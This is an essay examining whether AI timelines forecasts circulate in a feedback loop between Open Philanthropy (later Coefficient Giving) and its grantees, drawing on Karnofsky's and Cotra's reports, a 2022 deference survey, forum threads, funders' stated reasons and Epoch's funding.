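Holden Karnofsky published the summary *AI Timelines* in September 2021, when he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. It put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100, and linked to nine pieces of work in support. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, written the following year by two volunteers, Simon and Vasco, for a criticism contest, counted six of the nine as Open Philanthropy analyses. Karnofsky had disclosed that many of the nine came from Open Philanthropy. The other three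 were a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, and two essays on whether this century is likely to be unusually important. Only three of the nine gave a probability for transformative AI, or something close to it, by particular years.

| Forecast | Who produced it | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey of AI researchers | Outside researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
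| Biological anchors | Open Philanthropy | 18% | over 50% | 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | Open Philanthropy | 8% | 13% | about 20% |
| Overall judgement in the 2021 summary | Open Philanthropy | over 10% | about 50% | about 67% |

Cotra took her figures for the brain's computing power from another Open Philanthropy report. Its author had consulted outside experts in fields from neuroscience to physics, and Simon and Vasco found notes from 23 of those conversations. This chain of sources therefore reaches people outside the foundation at its third link. The chain for hardware prices leads outside sooner and ends in measurements. The weights on the biological anchors were Cotra's own judgement, so their source is inside the foundation.

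The survey was the only source of dates from outside the foundation. Karnofsky took some comfort from it because his own probabilities were not far from the researchers'. But he also thought the researchers seemed not to have considered the question very hard, and he warned against relying on them exclusively. Both positions are reasonable, but together they make the survey a weak check on his estimates, because the same doubts would have given him a reason to discount the researchers if they had disagreed with him.

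Simon and Vasco checked the three dated forecasts and found that Karnofsky had reported them fairly. His figures matched their own reading to one significant digit. They also fitted probability curves to the three forecasts and combined them in several ways. The curves gave 11% to 42% for 2060, somewhat below Karnofsky's 50%. They thought the gap was acceptable, partly because they had fitted the curves to the figures for 2036 and 2100. Karnofsky had not said how much weight he gave each source, and they asked him to do so.

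Their own weights were 65% for Cotra, 30% for the survey and 5% for Davidson, because they gave more weight to forecasts with narrower curves. This is standard when errors are independent, but we can't assume independence here, and the method almost removed Davidson's forecast, the most sceptical of the three. They established that Karnofsky represented his main sources honestly, but left open whether those sources were right. They did not check his reading of the other six pieces.

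Open Philanthropy had also commissioned outside reviews of Cotra's report and of Davidson's work on priors and economic growth. Cotra's reviewers included a machine learning professor at Toronto and a researcher at DeepMind. Another reviewer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which had received Open Philanthropy money, and another had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder in the effective altruism movement. Davidson's reviewers included academic philosophers and economists. Several reviewers disagreed with the reports on significant points, and Open Philanthropy published the reviews. The reports on economic history and on past AI predictions had no such review.

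Karnofsky said the foundation's views began with vague versions of the arguments that he and some colleagues had "mostly or perhaps entirely picked up from other people". On many factual points, they relied on their impression of what others who had thought about the subject believed. They then wrote the reports, sent them to reviewers and found no fatal flaw, which left Karnofsky more confident.

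This is close to the suspected loop. Ideas circulated among people interested in AI risk, the foundation's staff developed them into reports, and the reports went back to the same people with the authority of the largest funder behind them. But the staff also turned loose impressions into arguments with stated assumptions that outsiders could criticize, and paid some outsiders to do so. Whether Karnofsky's extra confidence was justified depends on how likely those reviewers were to find a serious mistake if there was one. A reviewer who already accepted the general approach would probably question a parameter before questioning the whole framework.

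Karnofsky agreed with critics that the discussion was too small, homogeneous and insular. He accepted "some risk of self-delusion and insularity" because waiting decades for an expert consensus could mean acting too late. He also hoped that making the hypothesis better known and more influential would attract people able to refute it. That can happen, but a large foundation's backing also attracts people who already accept the hypothesis.

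### How grantees and others use the forecasts

A few pages about timelines, an illustrative sample rather than a representative one, show different ways of depending on these reports.

The most direct case is Epoch's *Grokking Bioanchors*, in which an organisation that receives the foundation's money explains a model that the foundation's employee built. It is a good source on how the model works but would be a poor second source for the date, since it repeats Cotra's estimate without testing it. Karnofsky had done something similar while at the foundation. In a companion post, *Forecasting transformative AI*, he called Cotra's approach the best available method for estimating timelines, but argued that it was better for bounding the date than for pinpointing it. A grantee who cites Cotra, Karnofsky and Epoch for a median around 2050 is therefore relying on a single forecast.

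Review articles need the same care. Convergence Analysis, a research group, compared notable predictions of transformative AI. Such comparisons are useful because they reveal disagreements and differing definitions. But the muscle papers Greenberg studied show what can go wrong when later authors cite only the review.

Grantees who argue for short timelines today often rely on other kinds of evidence. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, one of the foundation's grantees, published *The case for AGI by 2030*. Commenters on it argued about a survey of AI experts and the views of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. One discounted the experts because they had been too pessimistic before. In 2023 they had predicted that AI would not manage simple Python programming until 2025, although it probably already could. Another objected to a summary of Amodei's position and checked it against a 2023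 podcast transcript. Both sources report opinions, though anyone can check the experts' missed prediction.

The earliest median that Cotra thought plausible in her 2020 report was about 2040, and Karnofsky's summary put the 50% mark at about 2060. Neither date is near 2030, so the simplest version of the loop, in which applicants quote these forecasts back to the foundation, does not fit today's short timelines well. It fits 2020 and 2021 better. A loop could still run now through conversations, later statements by funders' staff, or data that the foundation paid for, but a search limited to citations of Cotra would miss these.

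### Studies of how far the field cites itself

The closest attempt to trace an AI risk claim through organisations with a common funder was about biological weapons, not timelines. In 2023 a critic on LessWrong followed the citations on biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI on whether some future models would be too dangerous to release openly. Several citations led back to one experiment, in which students without scientific training asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The experiment had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it could not show how much the chatbots had added. Open Philanthropy had funded both the Centre and an organisation where two of the experimenters worked, as well as several others in the chain of citations.

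The critic had found weak evidence behind a confident line of citations, and one of the paper's coauthors called the criticism of the cited studies valid. Other people pointed out that the paper explicitly did not claim that existing models were too risky. Some biosecurity researchers said that they withheld their strongest evidence because it could help an attacker. That may be true, but outsiders cannot check it. A researcher at a funded organisation could remember only one occasion when Open Philanthropy had suggested a specific project. Another commenter found work that the critic had not mentioned, also funded by Open Philanthropy, which argued that AI contributed little to biological risk. The replies make it less likely that the foundation had ordered the conclusion, but grantees can keep citing one another without being told what to conclude.

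In December 2023 leaders of the US House Science Committee made a similar complaint about the whole field, writing in a letter that AI safety research was often self-referential. A sociological study of the field treats forecasting as one of four activities that hold it together, along with safety research, prize competitions, and online forums and career advice. The study suggests why people in the field might come to share a timeline, but it doesn't measure how many of them took theirs from someone else.

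Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed coauthorship in 6,442 papers from 12 conferences. About 83% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies present harms such as bias, and 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the two. But researchers in most specialities work mainly with others in their field, so we can infer little from this about whether safety researchers copy each other's beliefs. Roytburg and Miller deliberately studied coauthorship instead of citations, and they left out preprints, where much of the safety literature first appears.

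The 2026 dataset *A genealogy of AI safety* tracks the field's funding and research through 323 events since 2005. Funding and research attention often arrived years apart, which is evidence against the idea that researchers simply work on whatever funders pay for. Its headline finding, that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, is less convincing because the dataset counts only grants with individual records. Its total for 2024 to mid-2026 is about $335 million, less than Coefficient Giving reports spending on its main AI safety work in 2025 alone.

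None of this work traces citations about timelines, and short timelines make such citations harder to trace. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field that has largely moved from academic journals to preprints and LessWrong posts. (Transformer disclosed that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so here a grantee is criticising its funder's circle.) Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told the magazine that people who expect AGI within two years may feel they have no time to write. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years elsewhere. People who expect AGI soon thus have a reason to skip slower forms of publication, in which outside reviewers check the sources.

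Much of the relevant evidence was never public. Greenberg could read grant proposals because a government agency held them and had to consider his request under freedom of information law, which does not cover private foundations. Someone would have to read the applications to foundations, including the rejected ones, to learn how often applicants cite a funder's own timeline back to it, and the foundations would have to agree to share them.

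## What people in the field say about whom they follow

Outsiders can't read most grant applications, but they can ask whose timelines people in the field trust. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke 2023) reports an October 2022 survey in which 91 users of LessWrong and the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, said whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines.

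The two most common answers, each given at least twice as often as any other, were Ajeya Cotra and the respondents themselves. People who named themselves meant that they relied on their independent impression, which many in the field call an "inside view". Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, each with at least about twice as many mentions as anyone further down. Clarke also scored the answers by rank, with three points for first place, two for second and one for third, which changed the order slightly but not the overall picture.

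The person these readers followed most in 2022 was a forecaster at the field's largest funder. This only weakly supports the claim that people in the field rely on funders' forecasts, because Clarke asked only for names. The answers don't show which respondents had grants, what dates they believed, or why they trusted the people they named.

### How many sources the names represent

Some of the people on the list share so many assumptions that they hardly count as separate sources. In *AI timelines deference*, a page of code for analysing the survey, McCaffary grouped people who had written reports together or had repeatedly expressed similar views in public. The "Open Philanthropy cluster" contained Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's 2020 report, usually called "bio anchors". Yudkowsky and his institute, MIRI, formed another group, and Kokotajlo was in a group of his own. Clarke added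 that the Open Philanthropy label was only for convenience and that other groupings were possible.

This grouping seems right. Someone who named Cotra, bio anchors and Karnofsky would have given three answers that come largely from one report, since Karnofsky's summary drew on it. Christiano, a safety researcher, also contributed to the report. Cotra knew of two studies that had tried to measure how fast algorithms improve. She did not examine one of them in detail and gave Christiano's reading of it instead, according to a passage of her report that a commenter quoted under Yudkowsky's post of December 2025. Christiano thought the study's results were consistent with algorithms improving fast enough to halve the computation needed for a fixed task every 13 to 36 months. Another commenter in the thread used Christiano's forecast as a guess at the foundation's view on when AI would win a gold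 medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Kokotajlo's view is less independent of Cotra's than his separate category suggests. In the thread under Yudkowsky's post, Kokotajlo recalled changing the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet to values he thought more accurate and getting a median of about 2030. He agreed that his later work built on hers, though another participant thought this gave her far too much credit. Yudkowsky asked why people did not admit that they started with an intuition and chose the inputs afterwards, if the same framework could produce either 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo replied that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, but he accepted that people often fit models to what they already believe. If Kokotajlo is right, respondents who named him were relying partly on Cotra's framework while rejecting her date, whereas on Yudkowsky's account they were at least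 following the judgement of someone other than Cotra.

Respondents who named Yudkowsky had no stated date to adopt. He summed up his reply to Cotra's report as "You don't know, I don't know", and said that if she insisted on a direction, her timelines were too long. One commenter inferred that his median was somewhere from 2028 to 2030, based on a not very serious 2017 bet, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and a December 2022 tweet about whether children conceived then would live to see kindergarten. Karnofsky, in the same thread, called Yudkowsky's public statements on timelines vague and hard to interpret. Someone who defers to a person who hasn't stated a date adopts a general sense that time is short, which is harder to trace or check than a number.

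### What the answers hide

Clarke did not think the 91 respondents were representative of forum users, let alone of people whose decisions depend on timelines. They volunteered after seeing an advertisement in Clarke's 2022 essay on deference, which mentioned Cotra and her framework in its sample statements. Seeing her name may have prompted some respondents to name her. Kokotajlo had suggested the survey, so people who followed his work may also have been more likely to hear about it.

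Other problems probably made deference look rarer than it was. Clarke had expected fewer people to say they followed their own view, and suspected that some said this because it is "cool" to have one. A commenter called jtm thought this could happen even in an anonymous survey, because people don't like admitting to themselves that they have no view of their own. jtm suggested reading the results as an answer to "Who do people claim to defer to?"

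One reader who had taken the survey described doing something like this. They thought they might have answered "inside view", but could not remember. They had actually been relying on confusion, disagreements with other people's methods, and intuitions picked up from the people around them. Their view felt like their own, but Cotra's dates of 2040 and 2050 and Kokotajlo's five to seven years had strongly influenced it. This is only one person, but it shows how someone who answers "myself" could still be deferring to the next two names on the list.

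Clarke suspected that some of the people named less often themselves deferred to Cotra or to others near the top, which would make deference more concentrated than the tally showed. The rankings also don't show how much weight respondents gave each source. Someone who relies 95% on their own reasoning and 5% on Cotra would give the same ranking as someone who relies 55% on their own reasoning and 45% on Cotra.

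These errors bias the results in opposite directions, and the survey provides no way to measure them. But a sample answer in an essay could hardly explain all of Cotra's lead. It seems safe to say that nobody had more influence than Cotra on the timelines of engaged forum users in late 2022.

A dispute over 80,000 Hours' career guide to software engineering shows how a published claim can rest on deference to insiders. 80,000 Hours invited a reader to comment on the guide, and the reader questioned a sentence saying that many experts "now" thought it reasonably likely that current machine learning methods could produce transformative AI. The word "now" implied that the share of such experts was growing, but there was no citation. According to the reader, one of the main people behind Anthropic replied that the share was indeed growing, and did not want to lose such an important point to "measurability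 bias". The guide's writer had no good data beyond a few surveys, but trusted the Anthropic insider and others to know the field, and left the sentence unchanged.

The writer later defended the decision, arguing that the claim was weak, that many people besides the Anthropic insider had informed it, and that the reader had agreed at the time that the insider was probably right. The writer also conceded that a footnote would have helped. The reader answered that a claim about a change in expert opinion still needed evidence, and that a sample of AI safety researchers would lean towards one answer. Since the two agree on the main facts, this is better evidence than most recollections. The insider worked at an AI company, not a foundation, so the case does not show anyone following a funder. But people who read the guide and concluded that expert opinion was shifting could not tell how much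 of the claim rested on private conversations. If they later said that powerful AI seemed close, they would have been repeating views from those conversations as their own.

Respondents made little use of sources less closely tied to the funder. Clarke was surprised by how few deferred to Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, or to surveys of AI researchers, but approved, because many of the surveyed researchers had given inconsistent answers and forecasting is not their job. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the results, noted that Epoch AI had given more weight than respondents did to Metaculus and to Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, and less to Cotra. In this comparison, Epoch, which the foundation funds, relied less on the foundation's forecaster than the forum users did.

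Nobody appears to have repeated the survey. ChatGPT came out the month after it, so the survey's ranking describes the field just before a large change in what people believed about AI.

### Whether grantees adopt their funders' views

Respondents may have trusted Cotra for her reasoning, her position at a funder, or both. In the December 2025 thread, Yudkowsky argued that money mattered a great deal. He thought the foundation's long timelines had controlled its funding, and that what looked from outside like "grantees telling the grantmaker what it wants to hear" was standard bureaucratic behaviour. Asked how this could distort the work of earnest researchers, he said that funders select people who suit them and that researchers know implicitly "where their bread is buttered". He did not estimate how much the selection and the implicit knowledge each contributed. Staff had told him directly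 which premises MIRI should address, but he inferred his claim about other grantees from how institutions usually behave. He also described himself as an outsider who had not engaged much with the foundation.

Yudkowsky gave one example that others could examine, saying that a funder could hire superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, and get back far too low a probability of rapid AI progress. A commenter replied that the superforecasters had expected slower progress than the foundation's own staff, so if they had been trying to please the funder they would have given earlier dates. Yudkowsky then suggested that the foundation had quietly signalled that it wanted disagreement, but only towards later dates, and pointed to the winners of an essay contest it had run. The commenter said one could just as easily argue that a dysfunctional funder would want outsiders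 to sound more extreme than itself, so that its own view looked moderate. The commenter had the stronger argument, because a theory that predicts conformity whether forecasters agree or disagree with the funder can't be tested by looking at their forecasts. Yudkowsky moved somewhat towards the view that the superforecasters had made an honest mistake.

The best direct evidence against Yudkowsky came in a reply to him from a former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy funded. The researcher had once asked someone from the foundation what they believed about some question, and the person declined to answer because they did not want grantees "overfitting to their beliefs". The researcher found this frustrating and argued, without success, that the centre's staff were too opinionated to adopt a funder's views unquestioningly. The reply shows that at least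 one person at the foundation saw the danger of grantees adopting its views and tried to prevent it, even though this limited the conversation.

It does not show that the precaution worked. Grantees could read Cotra's forecast once she shared it, however discreet her colleagues were in meetings. The researcher accepted that grantees might have conformed anyway, and said that some communities had certainly deferred a lot to Open Philanthropy. The researcher guessed that they deferred because its staff had a reputation as good thinkers, much as many LessWrong readers defer to Yudkowsky, and that both groups underestimate how much they defer. That seems plausible, but reputation and money are hard to separate, because the staff got their reputation partly by spending months or years on timelines, which the foundation's money let them do.

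Both recollections can be accurate. When a foundation disagrees with an applicant, it might say which premises the applicant should address, yet not volunteer opinions to a research centre it already supports. Different employees may also have had different habits.

Grantees may also conform to views that the funder does not hold. In another discussion, a critic of the field recalled senior scholars who feared that Open Philanthropy would not fund them because of some critical papers. The critic had asked them for evidence and found none of it convincing, and the critic's own experience with the foundation's staff had been the opposite. Someone at Open Philanthropy wrote separately that most of the guesses they had heard about why it turned down a proposal were wrong. An applicant who fears a funder and guesses wrongly what it wants could change what they say about timelines even if the funder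 has done nothing.

People are more likely to guess wrong about what others believe when those beliefs are kept secret. Another participant in the Yudkowsky thread remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or whom it regarded as senior advisers on AI. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted that nobody repeat this. They feared that being open would persuade others to get involved in AI without convincing them that it was dangerous. William MacAskill's recollection fits this account. He wrote in a reply to Yudkowsky on the EA Forum that in 2017 many people, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff, expected AI in 10 to 20 years.

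If so, an applicant who adopted a published median of 2050 might have moved away from what some of the foundation's advisers privately believed. We can't check this, because the participant would not name the speakers or give details. Someone replied that people should publish hashes of beliefs they have to keep secret. A hash is a short code computed from a text. It doesn't reveal the text, but the writer can use it later to prove what they wrote.

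Yudkowsky thought the pressure to conform also affected the foundation's own staff, whom he saw as earnest people who underestimated how hard it is to form timelines uninfluenced by "what plays well with our funders and friends". The staff do depend on Tuna and Moskovitz, somewhat as grantees depend on the staff, but Yudkowsky gave no example of a donor's opinion changing a forecast. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had disagreed with parts of the reports when they came out, granted that working at a big funder was somewhat "confounding" for the reports' writers. He thought this mattered much less than the benefit of having someone set out the reasoning in enough detail for others to argue with.

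Several people in the thread were defending their own past judgements, and all of them were writing three years after ChatGPT changed how a forecast of 2050 looked. Even an honest grantee might not know whether a funder shaped their views. Someone who adopts a funder's view after two years of talking with its staff may remember being persuaded by good arguments, and may be right. Checking would require a record of what that person believed before the first grant. The thread is also a poor place to find people who never applied because they assumed the foundation would reject their views.

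People's recollections do sometimes correct the written record. One commenter found no grant matching a forecasting project among the foundation's published grants and concluded that the foundation had not paid for it. The project's organiser replied under Yudkowsky's post that the foundation had, probably by paying the forecasting company directly. Measuring shared funding from grant databases alone will miss cases like this.

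### When deference makes timelines longer

Deference to a funder can also make people too relaxed, as Yudkowsky complained. Suppose a funder's published median is 2050, and its applicants would each say 2035 if they relied only on their own reasoning. If they all move halfway towards the funder before applying, they will give 2042 or 2043 in their applications. Grant officers will see a disagreement of about seven years when the real one is fifteen. If the funder then moves halfway towards its applicants, its median will be about 2046. It would have moved to 2042 or 2043 if the applicants had given their independent impressions.

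In this example, the applicants' deference hides their disagreement with the funder. They understate their urgency, and the funder changes its mind more slowly than it should if their reasoning is sound. If the funder starts at 2035 and the applicants at 2050, the same deference causes the opposite error, keeping the funder's date too early for longer.

One forecast can also move different people in opposite directions. A commenter replying to Yudkowsky recalled that when Cotra's report appeared, a number of people in effective altruism had longer timelines than hers, and that the report helped shorten them. A reader who began at 2100 and another who began at 2030 could both have moved toward 2050. People in the field would then have seemed to agree more than the evidence alone had led them to, though their average date might barely have changed.

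Following the boldest voices instead would also have been risky. In a reply to Yudkowsky, MacAskill described what he called the "Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017", when a couple of leading safety researchers began arguing for five-year timelines and the game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero had already alarmed people. He thought the researchers were remarkably insightful about the importance of scaling up AI systems but obviously too aggressive about the date. Someone who deferred to them completely would have expected AGI by about 2022.

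One EA Forum commenter, who put a 50% chance on AI fully automating AI research within five years, usually states probabilities close to their independent impression to avoid "deference cascades". Taking other experts' views into account makes the commenter's median somewhat later, but also raises the probability of very early dates. The commenter said the two kinds of estimate are hard to separate because even the independent one came partly from talking to many people.

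Around the start of 2025, Cotra wrote that her timelines had become substantially shorter and that she now deferred heavily to engineers at METR, which evaluates AI models, and at Redwood Research, a safety organisation that Open Philanthropy had funded. She thought they understood the conceptual arguments as well as she did and had far more practical experience with the latest systems, which she still did not use regularly in her work. Anyone who adopted Cotra's timelines after that was therefore relying partly on these engineers' judgement.

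## What funders say changed their own timelines

Cotra's deference to engineers at METR and Redwood is the clearest recorded case of someone at a funder treating a grantee's opinion as evidence about when AI will arrive. Her deference may have been reasonable, since the engineers knew things that she could not have put in her own report.

Funders' public statements give some idea of how common this is. The reasons they give for changing their timelines fall into four groups: events in the world, opinions of grantees and close associates, opinions of people at AI companies, and the funder's own experience. People don't always know or disclose why they changed their minds, so the stated reasons may differ from what influenced them.

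### Karnofsky's reasons in 2016

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%.

He looked first at surveys and at trends in computing power, and gave neither much weight. In the survey he considered most useful, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to do most human jobs by 2024. But he thought the respondents had answered without much reflection, and he worried that people who engage with such questions are unusually enthusiastic about AI.

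Karnofsky relied more on long conversations with friends who advised him, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Together with three other early-career researchers, they listed "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people can do and AI could not. It was not clear that the list was long, or that anything on it required decades of trial and error. The group's guesses suggested a 10% or greater chance within 20 years. Karnofsky wrote that he could have settled on a much lower figure if the list had been longer and more varied, or if his advisers had given different odds.

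He openly acknowledged that a handful of people's opinions mattered a great deal, but he also cited events that anyone could check. The best image-recognition systems had cut their error rate on a standard test from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below the 5.1% of a trained human, and AlphaGo had just beaten one of the world's best Go players.

Cotra's and Davidson's reports were still years away, so the advisers had no such forecast to repeat, and this was not yet the suspected loop. But outsiders could not check the most important evidence. Karnofsky said he could think of no way for readers to reach his view of the open problems except by becoming experts or forming their own "high-trust relationships" with experts. His worry about enthusiastic survey respondents also applies to young researchers who had chosen to work on AI.

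Later in 2016 he described a broader change in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. For years he had taken the lack of expert support for MIRI's arguments as a sign that experts had good replies to them. Then Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made similar arguments, drew serious attention, and met no criticism from AI researchers that he found compelling. He concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise. He wrote that in future he would take an argument more seriously if it had caught the attention of well-placed people in effective altruism.

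In the same document he said that Open Philanthropy now wanted to make grants to help that community grow. Together, these two decisions are the closest thing in the written record to a funder deliberately setting up the loop. If a foundation takes a community's attention as a sign that an argument is good, and also funds the community's growth, it will have paid for some of the attention it later sees.

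Karnofsky was writing about which arguments deserve investigation, though, not about dates. He also had some grounds for trusting the community. Between 2013 and 2015, Open Philanthropy had applied its own criteria to possible causes and favoured several that the community was already excited about, including farm animal welfare and biosecurity. But this shows only that the community's excitement predicted Karnofsky's conclusions. He called his changing social circle a relatively minor factor, while noting that he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who led the new grants to the community.

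### What the foundation's leaders cite now

Karnofsky oversaw the foundation's work on AI risk until 2022. In December 2025 he commented on Yudkowsky's post that he now put the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 above 50%. He did not explain there why his estimate had changed. Some of the foundation's analysis had already pointed to earlier dates before ChatGPT led people to take them seriously. Davidson's takeoff report, which implied shorter timelines than Cotra's, came out two months after ChatGPT, but someone who helped build its model recalled that the basic argument was in place by December 2021.

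The fullest recent account is the March 2026 letter by Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving. Berger had spent most of his time there on global health and was at first sceptical of his colleagues' work on AI. At the start of each of the last few years, he half expected AI progress to slow, but it didn't. He cited an index of AI capabilities from Epoch AI, METR's measurements of the length of software tasks AI can complete, and software that Anthropic's coding agent had helped write. He also cited a finding by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) that new models were reaching benchmarks faster than most experts and superforecasters had predicted. In a footnote he added that this kind of extrapolation from recent gains is exactly what can drive bubbles.

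When the foundation's AI teams advertised for more grantmakers in May 2026, they wrote that many employees of leading AI companies increasingly expected full automation of AI research within a year or two. They also pointed to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system. In a later post for Coefficient Giving, Emily Oehlsen also cited company revenue and her own use of AI.

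| Statement | Events and measurements | Opinions of associates or unnamed experts | Opinions of AI company staff | Own experience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karnofsky, May 2016 | Image and speech recognition, AlphaGo | Technical advisers | Some industry researchers among those consulted | – |
| Berger, March 2026 | Epoch's index, METR's tests, FRI's comparison, AI-written software | People with short timelines, who had predicted better than he had | – | Repeatedly expected a slowdown that did not come |
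| Recruiting post, May 2026 | Mythos Preview | – | Expected full automation of AI research in a year or two | – |
| Oehlsen, later in 2026 | Capabilities, coding agents, company revenue | "Many experts" | Possibly among the experts | Daily use of AI |

Most of the reasons funders gave in 2026 are events or measurements, whereas the argument in 2016 relied heavily on advisers' judgement. We would expect this change if there is simply much more to observe now. None of these funders wrote that they had shortened their timelines because applicants sounded worried.

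Berger and Oehlsen both noted that people with short timelines had so far been right. Judging forecasters by their records is much better than counting how many of them agree. But after several years of fast progress, the people who always predict the fastest progress will have the best records, even if they would not have noticed a slowdown coming.

### Who the "many experts" are

Oehlsen did not name the experts, so there is no way to calculate what share of them the foundation funds. They might be researchers in large surveys, few of whom have any connection to the foundation, or the company employees her colleagues had cited in May. They might also be people at organisations like Redwood, which was in line for more than $70 million over two years from Coefficient Giving when she wrote her post.

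The foundation and outside experts have also become harder to tell apart. Cotra and Davidson left the foundation in 2025, as did Joe Carlsmith, who wrote its report on the risk of power-seeking AI. Berger wrote that METR and Forethought, another research organisation, could be good places for their kind of work, and that the foundation could support some of it. A forecast from such an organisation might come from a former foundation employee, a current grantee or someone who is both.

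Oehlsen gave the experts' shift as a reason for the foundation's urgency, but she did not credit them with changing her own mind, so their influence matters less than it might. She said that events and her own use of AI had done most to shorten her timelines. AI revenue is good evidence that funders and grantees are not just repeating each other's views, since a business that pays for a coding agent has probably not consulted an AI safety grantee about timelines. But revenue only shows that AI is useful, and one still has to guess how soon it will become transformative.

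Her own use of AI is also evidence from outside the feedback loop, and she is better placed than most to interpret it because she worked at DeepMind before joining the foundation in 2021. But her colleagues and applicants use the same models, so if they all become more impressed in the same month, they are reacting to one event and their agreement is not independent evidence.

The company employees' expectations are harder to assess. These employees can see unreleased models and know how much of their colleagues' work AI already does, so their expectations reflect information that funders could not get elsewhere. But they also chose to work at companies whose value depends on rapid progress, and they talk to one another all day. The foundation's teams quoted them in an advertisement meant to persuade people to apply, so we would not expect it to include employees with doubts.

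### Paying for the measurements

The foundation funds two of the organisations that Berger cited. Open Philanthropy recommended $6.3 million for FRI's research in December 2022. Epoch receives much more. Its $68 million renewal comes to about $22.7 million a year, and Epoch AI lists a general support grant of $22,732,096 from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, which looks like the first year's payment. The foundation probably already provided a large share of Epoch's income. Epoch raised over $10 million in 2025, according to Epoch AI (2026), and its donor list includes $8.5 million from the foundation in April of that year alone.

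The foundation's chief executive judges AI progress partly by an index from Epoch, which depends on the foundation's funding. A few months after he cited the index, his colleagues more than doubled their support for Epoch. The two organisations have also shared people, since Davidson was one of Epoch's two advisers when it launched. Epoch's staff could reasonably suspect that people will pay more for data about AI if they think AI is moving fast. This could matter even if nobody falsifies anything, because Epoch could choose to track quantities that are growing and neglect tasks on which AI has stalled.

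On the other hand, measurements are much easier to check than opinions. Anyone can rerun a benchmark to check a score, or compare an estimate of a data centre's size with satellite pictures and permits. Epoch's staff, including Ege Erdil in 2023, have published some of the longest timelines in the field while funded by the foundation. A funder about to commit a billion dollars also has good reason to want early warning of a slowdown. And if no foundation paid for this work, more of the public's information would come from AI companies, which have a more obvious interest in looking successful.

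Other clients make Epoch less dependent on the foundation but have interests of their own. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists OpenAI, for which Epoch developed the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, along with Google DeepMind and a British government department. Epoch's conflict-of-interest statement acknowledges contracts with large AI labs.

The renewal seems a weak reason to doubt any particular number from Epoch, but a better reason to ask who chooses what Epoch measures and whether anyone without a stake in the answer repeats the important measurements. A more immediate risk is that readers of Berger's letter will count the same evidence more than once. Epoch's index, METR's tests and FRI's comparison all respond to the same new models. Their agreement makes it less likely that any one test is misleading, but it doesn't give three independent reasons to expect transformative AI soon. Berger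 also noted that METR was struggling to continue its measurements because AI could already do most of its test tasks, so those measurements are least certain for the newest models.

### Whether timelines decide the grants

The feedback loop would do less harm if funders made much the same grants regardless of when they expected AI to arrive. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, argued in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that this was roughly true of Open Philanthropy. He said many of its staff thought they could do more if AI arrived early, so they made grants with early arrival in mind even when the foundation's published median forecast was 2050. A former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI agreed, at least about technical research.

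Suppose a funder gives transformative AI by 2036 a 10% chance, and a dollar spent preparing for early AI does ten times as much good if AI comes early as a dollar spent preparing for late AI does if it comes late. The expected value of the first dollar is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and of the second 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Preparing for early AI is the better choice at any probability above 1 in 11, so grantees who persuaded the funder to raise its estimate from 10% to 50% would not change where the next dollar went. If the first dollar did only twice as much good, the threshold would be 1 in 3, and the same increase would move the next dollar from late AI to early AI. Neither Shlegeris nor anyone else in the discussion estimated the real ratio.

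Karnofsky's recollection supports Shlegeris. He wrote that a 10–50% chance by 2036 had seemed "plenty to motivate urgent action", and that between 2016 and 2022 he spent a lot of time on what the foundation should do if it had ten, five or three years. He compared himself to a trader who needs to decide whether to buy a stock and how to hedge, but doesn't need to work out a full probability distribution for its price. In his view, following the people with the shortest timelines would often have led to worse grants, because many of them wanted to do less policy work and give money out as fast as possible.

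Both men had reasons to defend the record, since Karnofsky had made the decisions and Shlegeris runs a grantee. But Shlegeris could quote Karnofsky from 2016, long before the argument with Yudkowsky. Karnofsky wrote then that AI would probably have remained a focus area without the 10% estimate, but that the estimate was important to giving it such high priority. That supports Shlegeris's claim that the chance of early AI drove the grants, and shows that the probability affected how much the foundation spent.

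Timelines clearly affect some decisions today. In May the foundation's AI teams wrote that as their timelines shortened, they had turned towards recruiting founders for new organisations and closed an open call for proposals to free up staff. One team now plans specifically for transformative AI within the next few years, while the others plan for a range of timelines. Oehlsen also described faster approvals, including one for a $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. Faster investigations help if time is short, but they also leave grant officers less time to ask where an applicant's sense of urgency came from.

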